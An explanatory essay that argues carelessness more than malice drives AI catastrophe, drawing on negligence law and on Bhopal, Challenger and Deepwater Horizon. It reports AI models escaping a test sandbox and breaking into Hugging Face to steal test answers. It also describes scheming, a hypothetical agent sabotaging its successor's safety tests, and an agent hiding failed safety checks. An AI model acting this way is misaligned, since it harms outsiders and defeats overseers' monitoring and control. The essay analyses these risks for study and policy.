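# Negligence Rather than Malice as the Main Cause of AI Catastrophe

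## What is negligence, and how does it differ from malice, recklessness and accident?

Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the word refers to one account of how a catastrophe could happen, in which a company builds or runs a dangerous system without the care that the danger requires. In the two better-known accounts, somebody uses an AI system to do harm, or the system itself works against its makers. The negligence account requires neither a malicious user nor a hostile system. Its central idea comes from the law, where judges and legislators have long had to distinguish people who mean harm from people who ignore a danger, people who fail to see one, and people who are merely unlucky.

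### One escape, five explanations

Suppose a company has trained an AI model that is very good at breaking into computer systems, and tests it overnight on a closed network. By morning the model has reached the internet and shut down equipment in several hospitals, and sixty patients die. The cases that follow share these facts and differ only in what the director of the test knew, wanted and did beforehand.

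One director might connect an AI model to a live network because she wants hospitals to fail. Another might wish the hospitals no harm but connect the model to get a result before a rival does, even though it attacked whatever it could reach on every earlier run and she is practically certain it will do so again. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for US states' criminal statutes, the first director acts *purposely*, because the harm is her "conscious object", while the second acts *knowingly*, because she is aware that the harm is practically certain to follow.

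Now suppose she did not expect an escape. A security engineer had warned her in a memo that the model had perhaps a one-in-twenty chance of finding a flaw in the network's gateway, and that repairing it would take two weeks. She read the memo and started the test that evening. This is *recklessness*, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Whether a risk is justifiable depends partly on the reason for taking it. A surgeon can knowingly take a one-in-twenty risk of losing a patient without being reckless if the patient would certainly die otherwise, but saving two weeks is a much weaker reason to take a risk.

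In the fourth version there was no memo because nobody had examined the gateway, though any competent team would have done so before putting such a model behind it. The director sincerely believed the network was sealed. She is *negligent* because, in the Code's terms, she should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but was not.

Finally, suppose the company took every reasonable precaution. It hired outsiders to attack the network, repaired the flaws they found, and kept staff on watch with a switch that cut the power. The model escaped through a hardware flaw that nobody in the field had reason to suspect, faster than the staff could react. This is a blameless accident. Everyday speech also uses "accident" for the fourth version, but the law is stricter. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3404. Accident*, an instruction that judges read to juries,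 a defendant charged with a crime of negligence escapes conviction only if the act was accidental *and* free of negligence.

The Code ranks its four mental states by blameworthiness, and proof of a more blameworthy state also satisfies a requirement for a lesser one. Where a statute requires only negligence, for example, proof of recklessness, knowledge or purpose is enough. The director who read the memo therefore counts as negligent too, although she is more blameworthy than a director who didn't know of the risk. When people blame a disaster on carelessness, they usually mean both kinds of conduct.

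"Malice" is harder to define. H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, a page from an open legal casebook, explains that the Code urges legislatures to drop terms like "maliciously" because they have no fixed meaning. California still uses the term in *Civil Code section 3294*, which allows punitive damages for malice and defines it to include despicable conduct carried on with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. A California jury might therefore find malice in the director who read the memo. The debate about AI catastrophe needs a narrower definition to keep malice distinct from negligence. In this narrower sense, malice is an intent to cause harm, whether a person's or, by analogy, a model's.

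The line between recklessness and simple inattention is harder to draw for companies, because it can be unclear whether a company knew of a flaw when its engineer did and its director did not. For punitive damages, section 3294 requires conscious disregard by an officer, director or managing agent, so a warning that reached only the engineer would not be enough. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on what it means for a corporation to know something, looks instead at the checks a company built. It treats deploying a high-stakes AI system with no validation procedure as an example of recklessness. Its example of negligence is a company that trained a medical diagnosis model mostly on data from one demographic group and never built the standard tests for performance on others. An advantage of this approach is that an organization cannot improve its legal position by keeping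 its executives uninformed.

### Judging by an outside standard

The director who believed that her network was sealed might protest that she did her honest best. An English court rejected that defence in 1837, in *Vaughan v. Menlove*. Menlove had stacked hay near the edge of his land, and over five weeks people repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire. When advised to take the stack down, he said that "he would chance it" and instead cut a sort of chimney through it, which may have made things worse. The hay ignited by itself and the fire destroyed two of Vaughan's cottages. Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have asked only whether he had acted in good faith to the best of his own judgment, and that a man should not be liable for lacking the highest intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal answered that such a rule would vary with each person, like the length of a foot, and so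 would be no rule at all. The law instead requires the caution that a man of ordinary prudence would observe.

Menlove knew of the danger, so by modern standards he was reckless. The court did not need to decide whether he was, because his failure to act with ordinary prudence made him liable whatever his state of mind.

Good intentions are therefore no defense to negligence, and neither is ignorance. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, applies this rule to everyone who builds AI models, from unpaid hobbyists to paid experts. The law would expect all of them to know what a reasonably prudent modeler knows. A company's sincere belief that it is the safest in its industry would not count in its defense, but the precautions it took would.

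How careless someone must have been depends on the kind of case. In ordinary civil cases, where an injured person sues for compensation, simple carelessness is enough. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law quoted in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, defines negligence as not exercising "reasonable care under all the circumstances". The factors it lists are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of taking precautions. The person suing must also show a duty of care, an injury and a causal link. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 425. "Gross Negligence" Explained* (2025) reserves the term *gross negligence* for someone who took no care at all, or who fell very far below what a careful person would have done. Most courts consider it different in degree from ordinary negligence, and it matters mainly where a statute or a signed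 waiver protects people from liability for anything less.

Criminal negligence requires more than ordinary carelessness. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 580. Involuntary Manslaughter* (2025), the act must be so different from what an ordinarily careful person would do that it amounts to disregard for human life or indifference to the consequences. The Model Penal Code similarly requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. An engineer who mistypes one rule in an otherwise well-tested gateway may therefore expose the company to a civil suit, but probably not to prosecution. A company that never tests the gateway and has nobody monitoring it faces a greater risk of prosecution. California courts also require caution in proportion to the apparent risk, so a lapse that would be trivial with a chatbot could be grossly negligent with a model that can attack hospitals.

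*Strict liability* dispenses with all this, since it makes a company pay for the harm it causes however much care it took.

### From the courtroom to the AI laboratory

A milder version of the imagined escape has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. The incident illustrates most of the field's vocabulary.

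OpenAI is a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The models were working as *agents*, taking actions with software tools over many steps (tens of thousands, by Hugging Face's count). The test environment was a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be cut off from outside systems. Stealing the answers is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

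Reward hacking is one form of *misalignment*, the general term for a model pursuing aims, or using means, that its developer did not intend. *Scheming* is a narrower and more alarming form, in which a model hides its aims from its developers in order to pursue them later. A scheming model is the closest thing in AI to a malicious plotter, whereas a model that cheats on a test may not intend to harm anyone. OpenAI described the July models as cheating.

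The models were also still inside the company. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model within the company, before or without public release, and it can go well beyond testing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) considers what happens when companies give parts of their own AI research to agents with an employee's permissions. If such an agent were misaligned, it could sabotage its successor's safety tests, and the developer might then unknowingly start using a more capable misaligned model. This could happen without anyone outside the company ever using either model.

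Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it "an open secret among AI developers" that they had long expected an incident like July's escape. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on criminal liability for AI agents, points out that several heads of AI companies have publicly predicted that AI may end the world, which is hard to reconcile with a plea that harm is unforeseeable. This general expectation of trouble makes a plea of ignorance much weaker, but it doesn't prove that anyone knew about the particular faulty gateway or consciously ran the specific risk that came true.

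### What counts as a catastrophe, and whose fault it might be

Here, a catastrophe means either sudden harm on a very large scale or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a numerical threshold for the first kind. It concerns risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The sixty hospital deaths would meet that threshold. It is low compared with human extinction, which some writers on AI have in mind, but a court could apply it. The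 statute also counts only "foreseeable and material" risks, so its definition uses some of the vocabulary of negligence.

For the second kind, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If that is right, a careless company could cause even this outcome with a model that does not seek power.

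When an AI system causes harm, the fault may lie with the person who used the model, the model itself, the company that built or deployed it, or more than one of these. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) considers three hypothetical cases: a computer worm escapes during a company's own testing, a model hacks into bank accounts after a user innocently tells it to make money, and a criminal builds a worm with a model released without effective safeguards. Only the third case involves a malicious person, and the second involves something like a misbehaving model. Yet the paper argues that in all three the developer is plausibly liable for failing to take due care. Users can also be careless, and a hospital or bank that gives an agent too much access may share the blame.

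Unlike the people and companies involved, an AI model cannot itself be held legally responsible. AI systems act with a good deal of independence but lack legal personhood, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026) think this mismatch undermines doctrines built around human mental states. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that if liability depends on intention, the use of AI programs might escape it altogether, and they propose objective standards of conduct instead. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the AI a legal person. Under either approach, the consequences fall on people and companies. A model's hidden aims could still matter a great deal in explaining what caused a disaster, even if no court could punish the model for them.

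### A weak thesis and a strong one

"Negligence is the main cause of AI catastrophe" can mean two things. On the weak reading, most catastrophes require carelessness by a developer or deployer. A criminal or a scheming model may also be involved, but reasonable care would have prevented the harm. On the strong reading, carelessness is the main cause, and policy should target it first.

*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) comes close to the strong reading of the July breach. It argues that the models got out because someone left the door open, and that "Congress should regulate the door." That would mean compulsory incident reports, independent audits of containment, liability for harm to outsiders and security standards for internal testing. The computer scientist Cal Newport likewise blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness". Both judgments concern a single incident, which cannot support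 a claim about most catastrophes, let alone ones much larger than any so far.

The strong thesis does not follow from the weak one, either. A factor can be necessary for a disaster without being its main cause, as oxygen is for a house fire. If a disaster requires both an open gateway and a misaligned model, removing either would prevent it, and calling one of them the main cause is partly a judgment about which one people can remove more easily and reliably. Someone who thinks that sandboxes are easy to fix and misalignment is hard to fix will lean toward the strong thesis, unlike someone who expects models to become able to escape any sandbox.

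After any disaster, someone can name a precaution that would have stopped it. If "reasonable care" just means taking that precaution, the weak thesis is true by definition and therefore uninformative. The blameless version of the hospital story is meant to rule out that definition. The thesis has content only if a company could take reasonable care, by a standard that does not depend on the outcome, and still lose control of its model.

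A defender could reply that if no known precaution can contain such a model, training it was careless. That may be true of some models. But taking care would then mean deciding not to build them, and a company that built one could still be negligent even if it scrupulously inspected its gateways every night.

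## How could carelessness alone lead to an AI catastrophe?

For years, classifications of AI risk had no separate category for carelessness. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described how risks were usually divided into *misuse*, where somebody uses AI unethically and often maliciously, and *accidents*, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both labels focus attention on the last step before the harm. Their example was a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief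 executive.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a further category, *structural risk*, for cases in which incentives push even competent, well-meaning people toward dangerous choices. They suggest treating such a disaster like an avalanche, by asking why the slope was so steep rather than what set it off. But a disaster can have both structural and negligent causes, as when Uber's engineers worked under pressure and also switched off a brake.

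Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, made a similar complaint in terms of negligence ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Krueger expects reckless and negligent deployment of AI to be the default unless governments regulate it. Calling the result an accident suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended it, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Several readers disagreed about the word "accident". Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Krueger's reply included a warning that applies to the strong thesis: people who blame careless developers may simply ask them to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that make them careless.

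*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale risks by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. Two of its six types involve criminals and states that use AI as a weapon. In two others, a developer means well but the technology has a bigger or worse effect than expected. The developer may be negligent or blameless, depending on what a careful company would have foreseen.

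Critch and Russell also describe *willful indifference*, using a fictional company whose employees complain that nobody is checking whether its automated product testing harms users, but it never seems convenient to change a profitable strategy. In the Model Penal Code's terms, this is closer to recklessness than to negligence. The remaining type, diffusion of responsibility, is hard to explain by blaming a particular person or group. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, and no one in particular was responsible.

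In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) treat "organizational risks" as a separate category from malicious use, AI races and rogue AIs. They argue that human error and poor procedures can cause a catastrophe even where nobody is malicious and competition is weak. They also think AI companies start at a disadvantage to nuclear engineers, who have a well-tested theory of how reactors work. However, they thought the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, would be a failure to stop AI races rather than carelessness.

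### Losing control without a hostile model

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organization Apollo Research, name two possible triggers for people losing control of an AI system, misalignment and what they call *pure malfunctions* (malfunctions other than misalignment). They argue that pure malfunctions might still happen occasionally even if researchers solved the alignment problem, because it is hard to guarantee in advance that none will.

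Researchers disagree about which abilities would let a model escape control and how strong those abilities would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on three things outside the model. The *deployment context* is the task and the setting. A model that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the army select targets. *Affordances* are the tools and resources through which a model can affect the world. *Permissions* are what its operators authorize it to do with them. Developers and deployers choose all three, so they can be careless about each.

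Most of the concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found in the literature end in *bounded* loss of control, in which people can eventually contain the damage, though perhaps with great losses. Writers describe extinction less often and less clearly. The argument that carelessness could cause a very large accident is therefore stronger than the argument that it could end humanity.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how lesser harms might add up to an existential catastrophe. In a polycrisis, AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and infrastructure failures, which make one another much worse. Bales assumes that no AI agent has insatiable goals and that no single actor dominates the world, so the catastrophe doesn't depend on a machine takeover or a dictator. Bales claims only that such a crisis is plausible enough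 to deserve study, and some of the harms involved are deliberate. The model still raises a difficulty for the negligence account, because if twenty companies each take slightly too little care, the joint effect could be catastrophic even though no single company's lapse would have been.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces each risk from a hazard, such as a dangerous ability, through an event that releases it, to the resulting harm. Care could fail between the hazard and the event, where there is usually something that somebody should have done to prevent the release.

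### A dangerous ability missed in testing

Suppose a company gives its testers three days before a release. They ask the model for help with a dangerous task in biology, get poor answers, and report that it lacks the ability. But Stix and colleagues define a capability as what a model can do under ideal conditions, and its first answers may fall far short of that. Testers need time to try other prompts, supply tools and let the model work for longer, and these testers stopped before doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that new abilities can appear without warning as developers put more resources into training, so results from the previous model are a poor substitute for these tests.

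A thorough capability test should reveal a model's dangerous abilities, and a gradual release should reveal any that the test misses while only a few people have access. A missed ability could cause widespread harm if the company releases the model to everyone at once, especially if people can download it, because the company cannot then take it back. Carelessness alone is not sufficient for a catastrophe with biological weapons, since somebody malicious must still use the ability. It could be sufficient if the model might use a missed ability unprompted. For example, a company that underestimates its model's hacking skill may test it in a sandbox secure enough only for a weaker model.

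Careful testers also miss things. KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than people do, had a flaw that let amateurs beat it consistently, and researchers found it only by deliberately attacking the program. Failing to notice an AI system's ability is therefore evidence of negligence only if reasonable testing would have revealed it.

### Poorly secured weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. If a company keeps the weights on a server that hundreds of employees can reach and sets no alarm for large outgoing transfers, an intruder who steals one employee's password can copy the whole model. Strict limits on access should stop such an intruder, and an alarm should interrupt the copying.

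This is worse than an ordinary data theft because people can go on copying the model indefinitely, while the developer can no longer monitor its users, ban them or repair its faults. The danger would be greatest with a model that someone had made harmful on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss AI "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists train a dangerous system in order to study it. Critch and Russell tell a milder story in which a social media company generates inventive hate speech to develop a filter, then accidentally leaks the collection. As with the missed ability, the worst outcomes usually require a malicious person to exploit what a careless one failed to secure.

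A safeguard can also exist without protecting anything. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a former launch officer's disclosure that, before 1977, the US Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros. Heartbleed, by contrast, was a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that went unreported for years. A company that lost its model weights through such a flaw might have taken every reasonable precaution.

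### An agent with too much access

The careless party can be a customer. Suppose an electricity company buys an agent to forecast demand. The agent only needs to read measurements, but setting up a restricted account takes a week, so an engineer lends it a control-room operator's login. Months later the agent misreads a faulty sensor, concludes that a line is overloaded and disconnects it. This is a pure malfunction, since the agent was trying to do its job. With read-only access, the worst it could have done was produce a bad forecast.

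The engineer ignored the *principle of least privilege*, a long-established computer security rule that a program should get only the permissions its task requires. Stix and colleagues recommend applying the rule to AI systems, and also checking beforehand how a failure could spread to connected systems. Such spread could turn one disconnected line into a catastrophe. When parts of a system affect one another quickly, staff may have no time to intervene before the blackout reaches hospitals and water pumps. The sociologist Charles Perrow considered accidents "normal" in such systems. Arnold and Toner (2021) predicted in *AI Accidents* that AI failures would become more damaging as machine learning entered power plants, hospitals and financial markets.

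Human operators also make mistakes, so using an AI agent that sometimes fails is not necessarily careless. Bales identifies two ways AI could still make accidents worse. Companies might use AI that makes more errors than people because it is so cheap. Or AI might make fewer errors but bring down an entire system when it does make one. A company that looked only at the average error rate would miss this second danger.

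### A training error that nobody notices

Developers often train a model by giving it a numerical reward for good answers. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI once accidentally reversed the sign of that reward while cleaning up code, so that training favored the worst answers. The model was meant to write helpful, uplifting text, but overnight it learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody halted the run.

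The researchers could hardly overlook that result, but a subtler error would be more dangerous. If a faulty reward taught an agent to hide a failed safety check in one task out of a thousand, ordinary quality tests might never reveal it. The original lapse could be as small as skipping a second person's review of a change to the reward code. Automatic alarms during training should catch a sudden change in behavior, and tests designed to find rare misconduct should catch what the alarms miss.

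Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault in one hospital's assistant is also present at every other hospital that uses the model. If the company also uses the model to help build its successor, the fault may carry over. Slow harms can go unnoticed for even longer. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, an email assistant learns from positive feedback whenever users send the replies it suggests. Nervous users send more of these replies, so the assistant gradually teaches users to distrust one another, and years pass before everyone notices.

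A model with a faulty reward is misaligned. If a company negligently puts it into service, both the misalignment and the negligence are to blame for the harm the model causes.

### Random errors or wrong goals

A model that consistently pursues a wrong goal resembles a malicious plotter. A model that fails at random is more like unreliable machinery, which engineers have long had to guard against. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They ran each model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

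Error = Bias² + Variance

*Bias* is the consistent part of the error, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time. *Variance* is the part that changes from one run to the next. The main measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its error is all variance.

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how often the model errs. Suppose an agent should always leave a valve shut, and each run scores 0 if it does and 1 if it opens the valve. An agent that opens the valve in 9 runs out of 10 has an average score of 0.9, so its squared bias is 0.81 and its variance is 0.09. Its error-incoherence is 0.09 divided by 0.90, or 10%. An agent that opens the valve in only 1 run out of 10 is far safer, but its error-incoherence is 90%, because its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance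 is still 0.09.

Hägele and colleagues tested leading models from the summer of 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Errors were also more incoherent in longer attempts at a question than in shorter attempts at the same question, though both were about equally accurate.

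Model size had mixed effects. In Qwen3, a family of open models, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although that second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably.

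Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehavior, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a plain-language summary, they imagine a model that intends to run a nuclear plant but starts reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, a company that knows its agents fail unpredictably on long tasks could not easily claim that it was surprised by an accident, because it can foresee that some agents will fail even if it cannot tell which.

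RobertM (2026) soon disputed the prediction in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that in most of the experiments larger models were no less consistent than smaller ones. RobertM added that a model with a tiny variance and an even smaller bias would score as highly incoherent, but that this would be no reason to think it harmless. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, admitted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy but defended the findings. Sohl-Dickstein argued that a model like the one RobertM described would be safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary between runs and over time. The paper's abstract now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence" where an earlier version used "incoherence".

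RobertM also objected that the paper assumed scheming away. Sohl-Dickstein answered that scheming would show up as bias, since a schemer consistently brings about an outcome its developers do not want. But researchers would detect that bias only if they observed the misbehavior. A model that answered test questions correctly in order to misbehave later would show no error on those questions.

The finding about long reasoning is more robust, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long chains of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers to a question, in which case the pattern would come from the questions and not from the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes between an agent that loses track of a safety instruction during a long task, one that never looks for the information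 that would reveal a danger, and one that understands the danger and acts badly anyway. It predicts, so far without experimental evidence, that losing track is the most common. If so, repeating the instruction just before a risky step should prevent many failures, and a developer who neglected such an easy precaution would have little excuse.

Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly chosen training goals. They worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve, so they consider research on reward hacking more important. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which the models were trying to get the answers to a test, looks more like this kind of error than like a distracted plant operator.

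### When safeguards fail together

Companies use several safeguards because any one of them may fail. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a stack of them lets little through as long as the holes are in different places.

Suppose a company protects every test run with a sandbox, a monitor that looks for suspicious actions, and an automatic shutdown, and that each of them fails in 1 run out of 20. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose that all three take their settings from one configuration file, and that in 1 run out of 100 a mistake in the file disables them all. The total risk is the chance of that mistake, plus the chance that the file is correct and the three safeguards fail anyway:

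1/100 + (99/100 × 1/8,000) ≈ 0.0101, or about 1 in 99

The risk is 81 times what the company believed. Over 1,000 runs, the company would have estimated a 12% chance of at least one complete failure, but it should expect about ten.

Adding another safeguard of the same kind hardly helps. A fourth safeguard that also fails 1 time in 20, and reads the same file, reduces the risk only from about 1 in 99 to 1 in 100. If it instead has separate settings and fails independently, the risk falls to about 1 in 2,000. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any shared weakness, such as a single administrator's password or one hurried team that installs every safeguard.

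Copies of a model can share a weakness too. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. A second copy of an agent checking the first would likewise catch random slips but could miss any mistake that both copies reliably make. A company with many layers of protection may look careful but still be negligent because nobody checked whether the layers shared a weakness.

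## What do past industrial disasters show about careless organisations?

Safeguards have also failed together in real disasters. In a few cases, official inquiries have established who knew of the danger and what they did about it. Four of the best documented are the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. No court or official inquiry has found that anyone involved wanted people to die, although Union Carbide, the American parent of the company that ran the Bhopal plant, has long blamed a saboteur.

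### Bhopal

The Bhopal plant, in central India, made pesticides from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a very poisonous liquid that reacts with water and gives off heat. Large tanks of it stood close to crowded housing. The designers included refrigeration to keep the tanks near 0°C, so that any reaction would start slowly. If gas escaped, a scrubber was meant to neutralize it and a flare tower to burn what was left.

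Union Carbide engineers visiting from the United States listed serious hazards at the Bhopal plant in 1982. That year a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, began publishing articles predicting a disaster. In September 1984 the company surveyed a sister plant in West Virginia, whose blueprints the builders at Bhopal had used. *Rethinking Bhopal*, an analysis by the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a campaign group, reports that the surveyors described how leaking cooling water could start a runaway reaction in a methyl isocyanate (MIC) tank. Union Carbide's American managers received the survey but did not forward it to India.

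Meanwhile, managers at Bhopal were taking the safeguards out of use. In *The Crime of Union Carbide 07*, the same group accuses one of them of stopping the refrigeration in June 1984 to save money. Union Carbide's report, quoted in the group's *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, confirms that the tank stood at 15 to 20°C and that staff had put the scrubber on standby in October. The flare tower was out of service because of a corroded pipe, according to the National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). The plant was no longer making MIC, which may have made the safeguards seem less urgent, but it still held about 83 metric tons.

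On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank at Union Carbide India's plant in Bhopal. At 11 p.m. an operator noticed that the pressure in the tank was higher than normal but still within the working range, according to *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, an account by Britain's safety regulator, HSE. Little more than an hour later the pressure was rising fast, and a cloud of gas drifted over nearby houses. India's government counts more than 5,000 deaths, and other estimates exceed 15,000.

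Union Carbide argues that a disgruntled worker let the water in on purpose. Even if that were true, the weak thesis would still fit, because the missing safeguards would have let the sabotage become a catastrophe. Neither the scrubber nor the flare tower could handle so large a release, so it is unclear how much they could have helped. A cold tank, however, would have given the operators much more time to act.

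The company paid $470 million in a 1989 settlement, so no court decided whether it was liable. Prosecutors first charged the accused with culpable homicide, but in 1996 India's Supreme Court reduced the charge to causing death by negligence, which carried at most two years in prison. A Bhopal court convicted seven surviving Indian managers and staff in 2010.

### Challenger

A contractor, Morton Thiokol, supplied the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments against the burning gas inside. The designers had expected the joints to close under pressure, but a 1977 test showed that they opened. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote in a 1979 memo that Thiokol's position on the design was "completely unacceptable". The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply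 to the memo.

On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring. Later flights had more damage. After a launch at 53°F in January 1985, inspectors found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that gas had got past the main seal. That October, a Thiokol manager wrote "HELP!" at the start of a report on the stalled repair effort.

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F for the next morning's launch of the space shuttle Challenger. In a teleconference that evening, engineers at Thiokol, the booster contractor, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they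 saw that nobody was listening. Then a senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund gave way. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that a rocket was ready, but that evening its managers were trying to prove that the rocket would fail and were unable to do so.

The NASA officials who could have stopped the launch never heard about the argument. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, phoned one of them minutes after it ended, but only to discuss the weather where ships would recover the boosters. He considered the seals a lower-level issue that his team had resolved. A general on the commission compared Mulloy's silence to arguing with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, then not mentioning it to the pilot.

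Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the commission's verdict as a finding that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. That wording is close to the legal test for negligence, but no court ruled on the matter. The government and Thiokol settled with several families, and Thiokol gave up $10 million of its fee without accepting liability. A federal court dismissed a suit against NASA by the pilot's widow because he was a serving naval officer.

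### Deepwater Horizon

In 2010 BP was drilling a well called Macondo in the Gulf of Mexico, using a rig owned by Transocean and cement from Halliburton. Heavy mud in a well keeps oil and gas from rising. On April 20 the crew was about to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, which would leave the cement to hold back the oil and gas. Crews first check the cement with a *negative pressure test*, in which they reduce the pressure in the well to zero and watch whether it stays there.

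The pressure rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch in one pipe and stayed at zero in another, which was blocked. BP's supervisors and the Transocean crew attributed the high reading to a "bladder effect", an explanation that nobody defended at the trial, and declared the test a success. About an hour later Donald Vidrine, BP's supervisor on duty, told Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston, about the readings by phone. Hafle said that a properly arranged test could not produce them. Closing the well at any time in the next 36 minutes would have prevented the blowout, but neither man ordered a new test, and Vidrine had the pumps restarted.

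BP and Transocean could also have learned from a near miss four months earlier. On another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, a crew passed the same kind of test and then watched gas rise up the pipe, as Offshore Engineer's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission* recounts. The lessons never reached the Deepwater Horizon, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

Eleven men died, and oil poured into the Gulf for 87 days. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), Judge Carl Barbier found BP reckless and Transocean and Halliburton negligent, and assigned them 67%, 30% and 3% of the fault respectively. He also held that BP had been grossly negligent for the purpose of pollution fines. He reasoned that Vidrine and Hafle had departed extremely far from reasonable care, because repeating the test was a very light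 burden compared with the harm it could prevent. As an alternative ground, he held that even if misreading the test was no worse than ordinary carelessness, BP's eight negligent acts, three of them driven by profit, together amounted to gross negligence.

BP still escaped punitive damages. The maritime law that Barbier had to apply allows them only when the recklessness comes from corporate policy or from an official who makes policy, and neither man made policy. Barbier seemed reluctant to apply the rule, observing that oil and gas presumably behave the same way whether an executive or a lower-level employee misreads the test.

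Southeast Texas Record's *Judge Barbier* reported that BP maintained the evidence did not support gross negligence. But Barbier refused to amend his findings or hold a new trial. In 2015 BP settled with the federal government and five states for about $20.8 billion. It had already pleaded guilty to manslaughter over the eleven deaths. Prosecutors also charged Vidrine and another supervisor with manslaughter but later dropped those charges.

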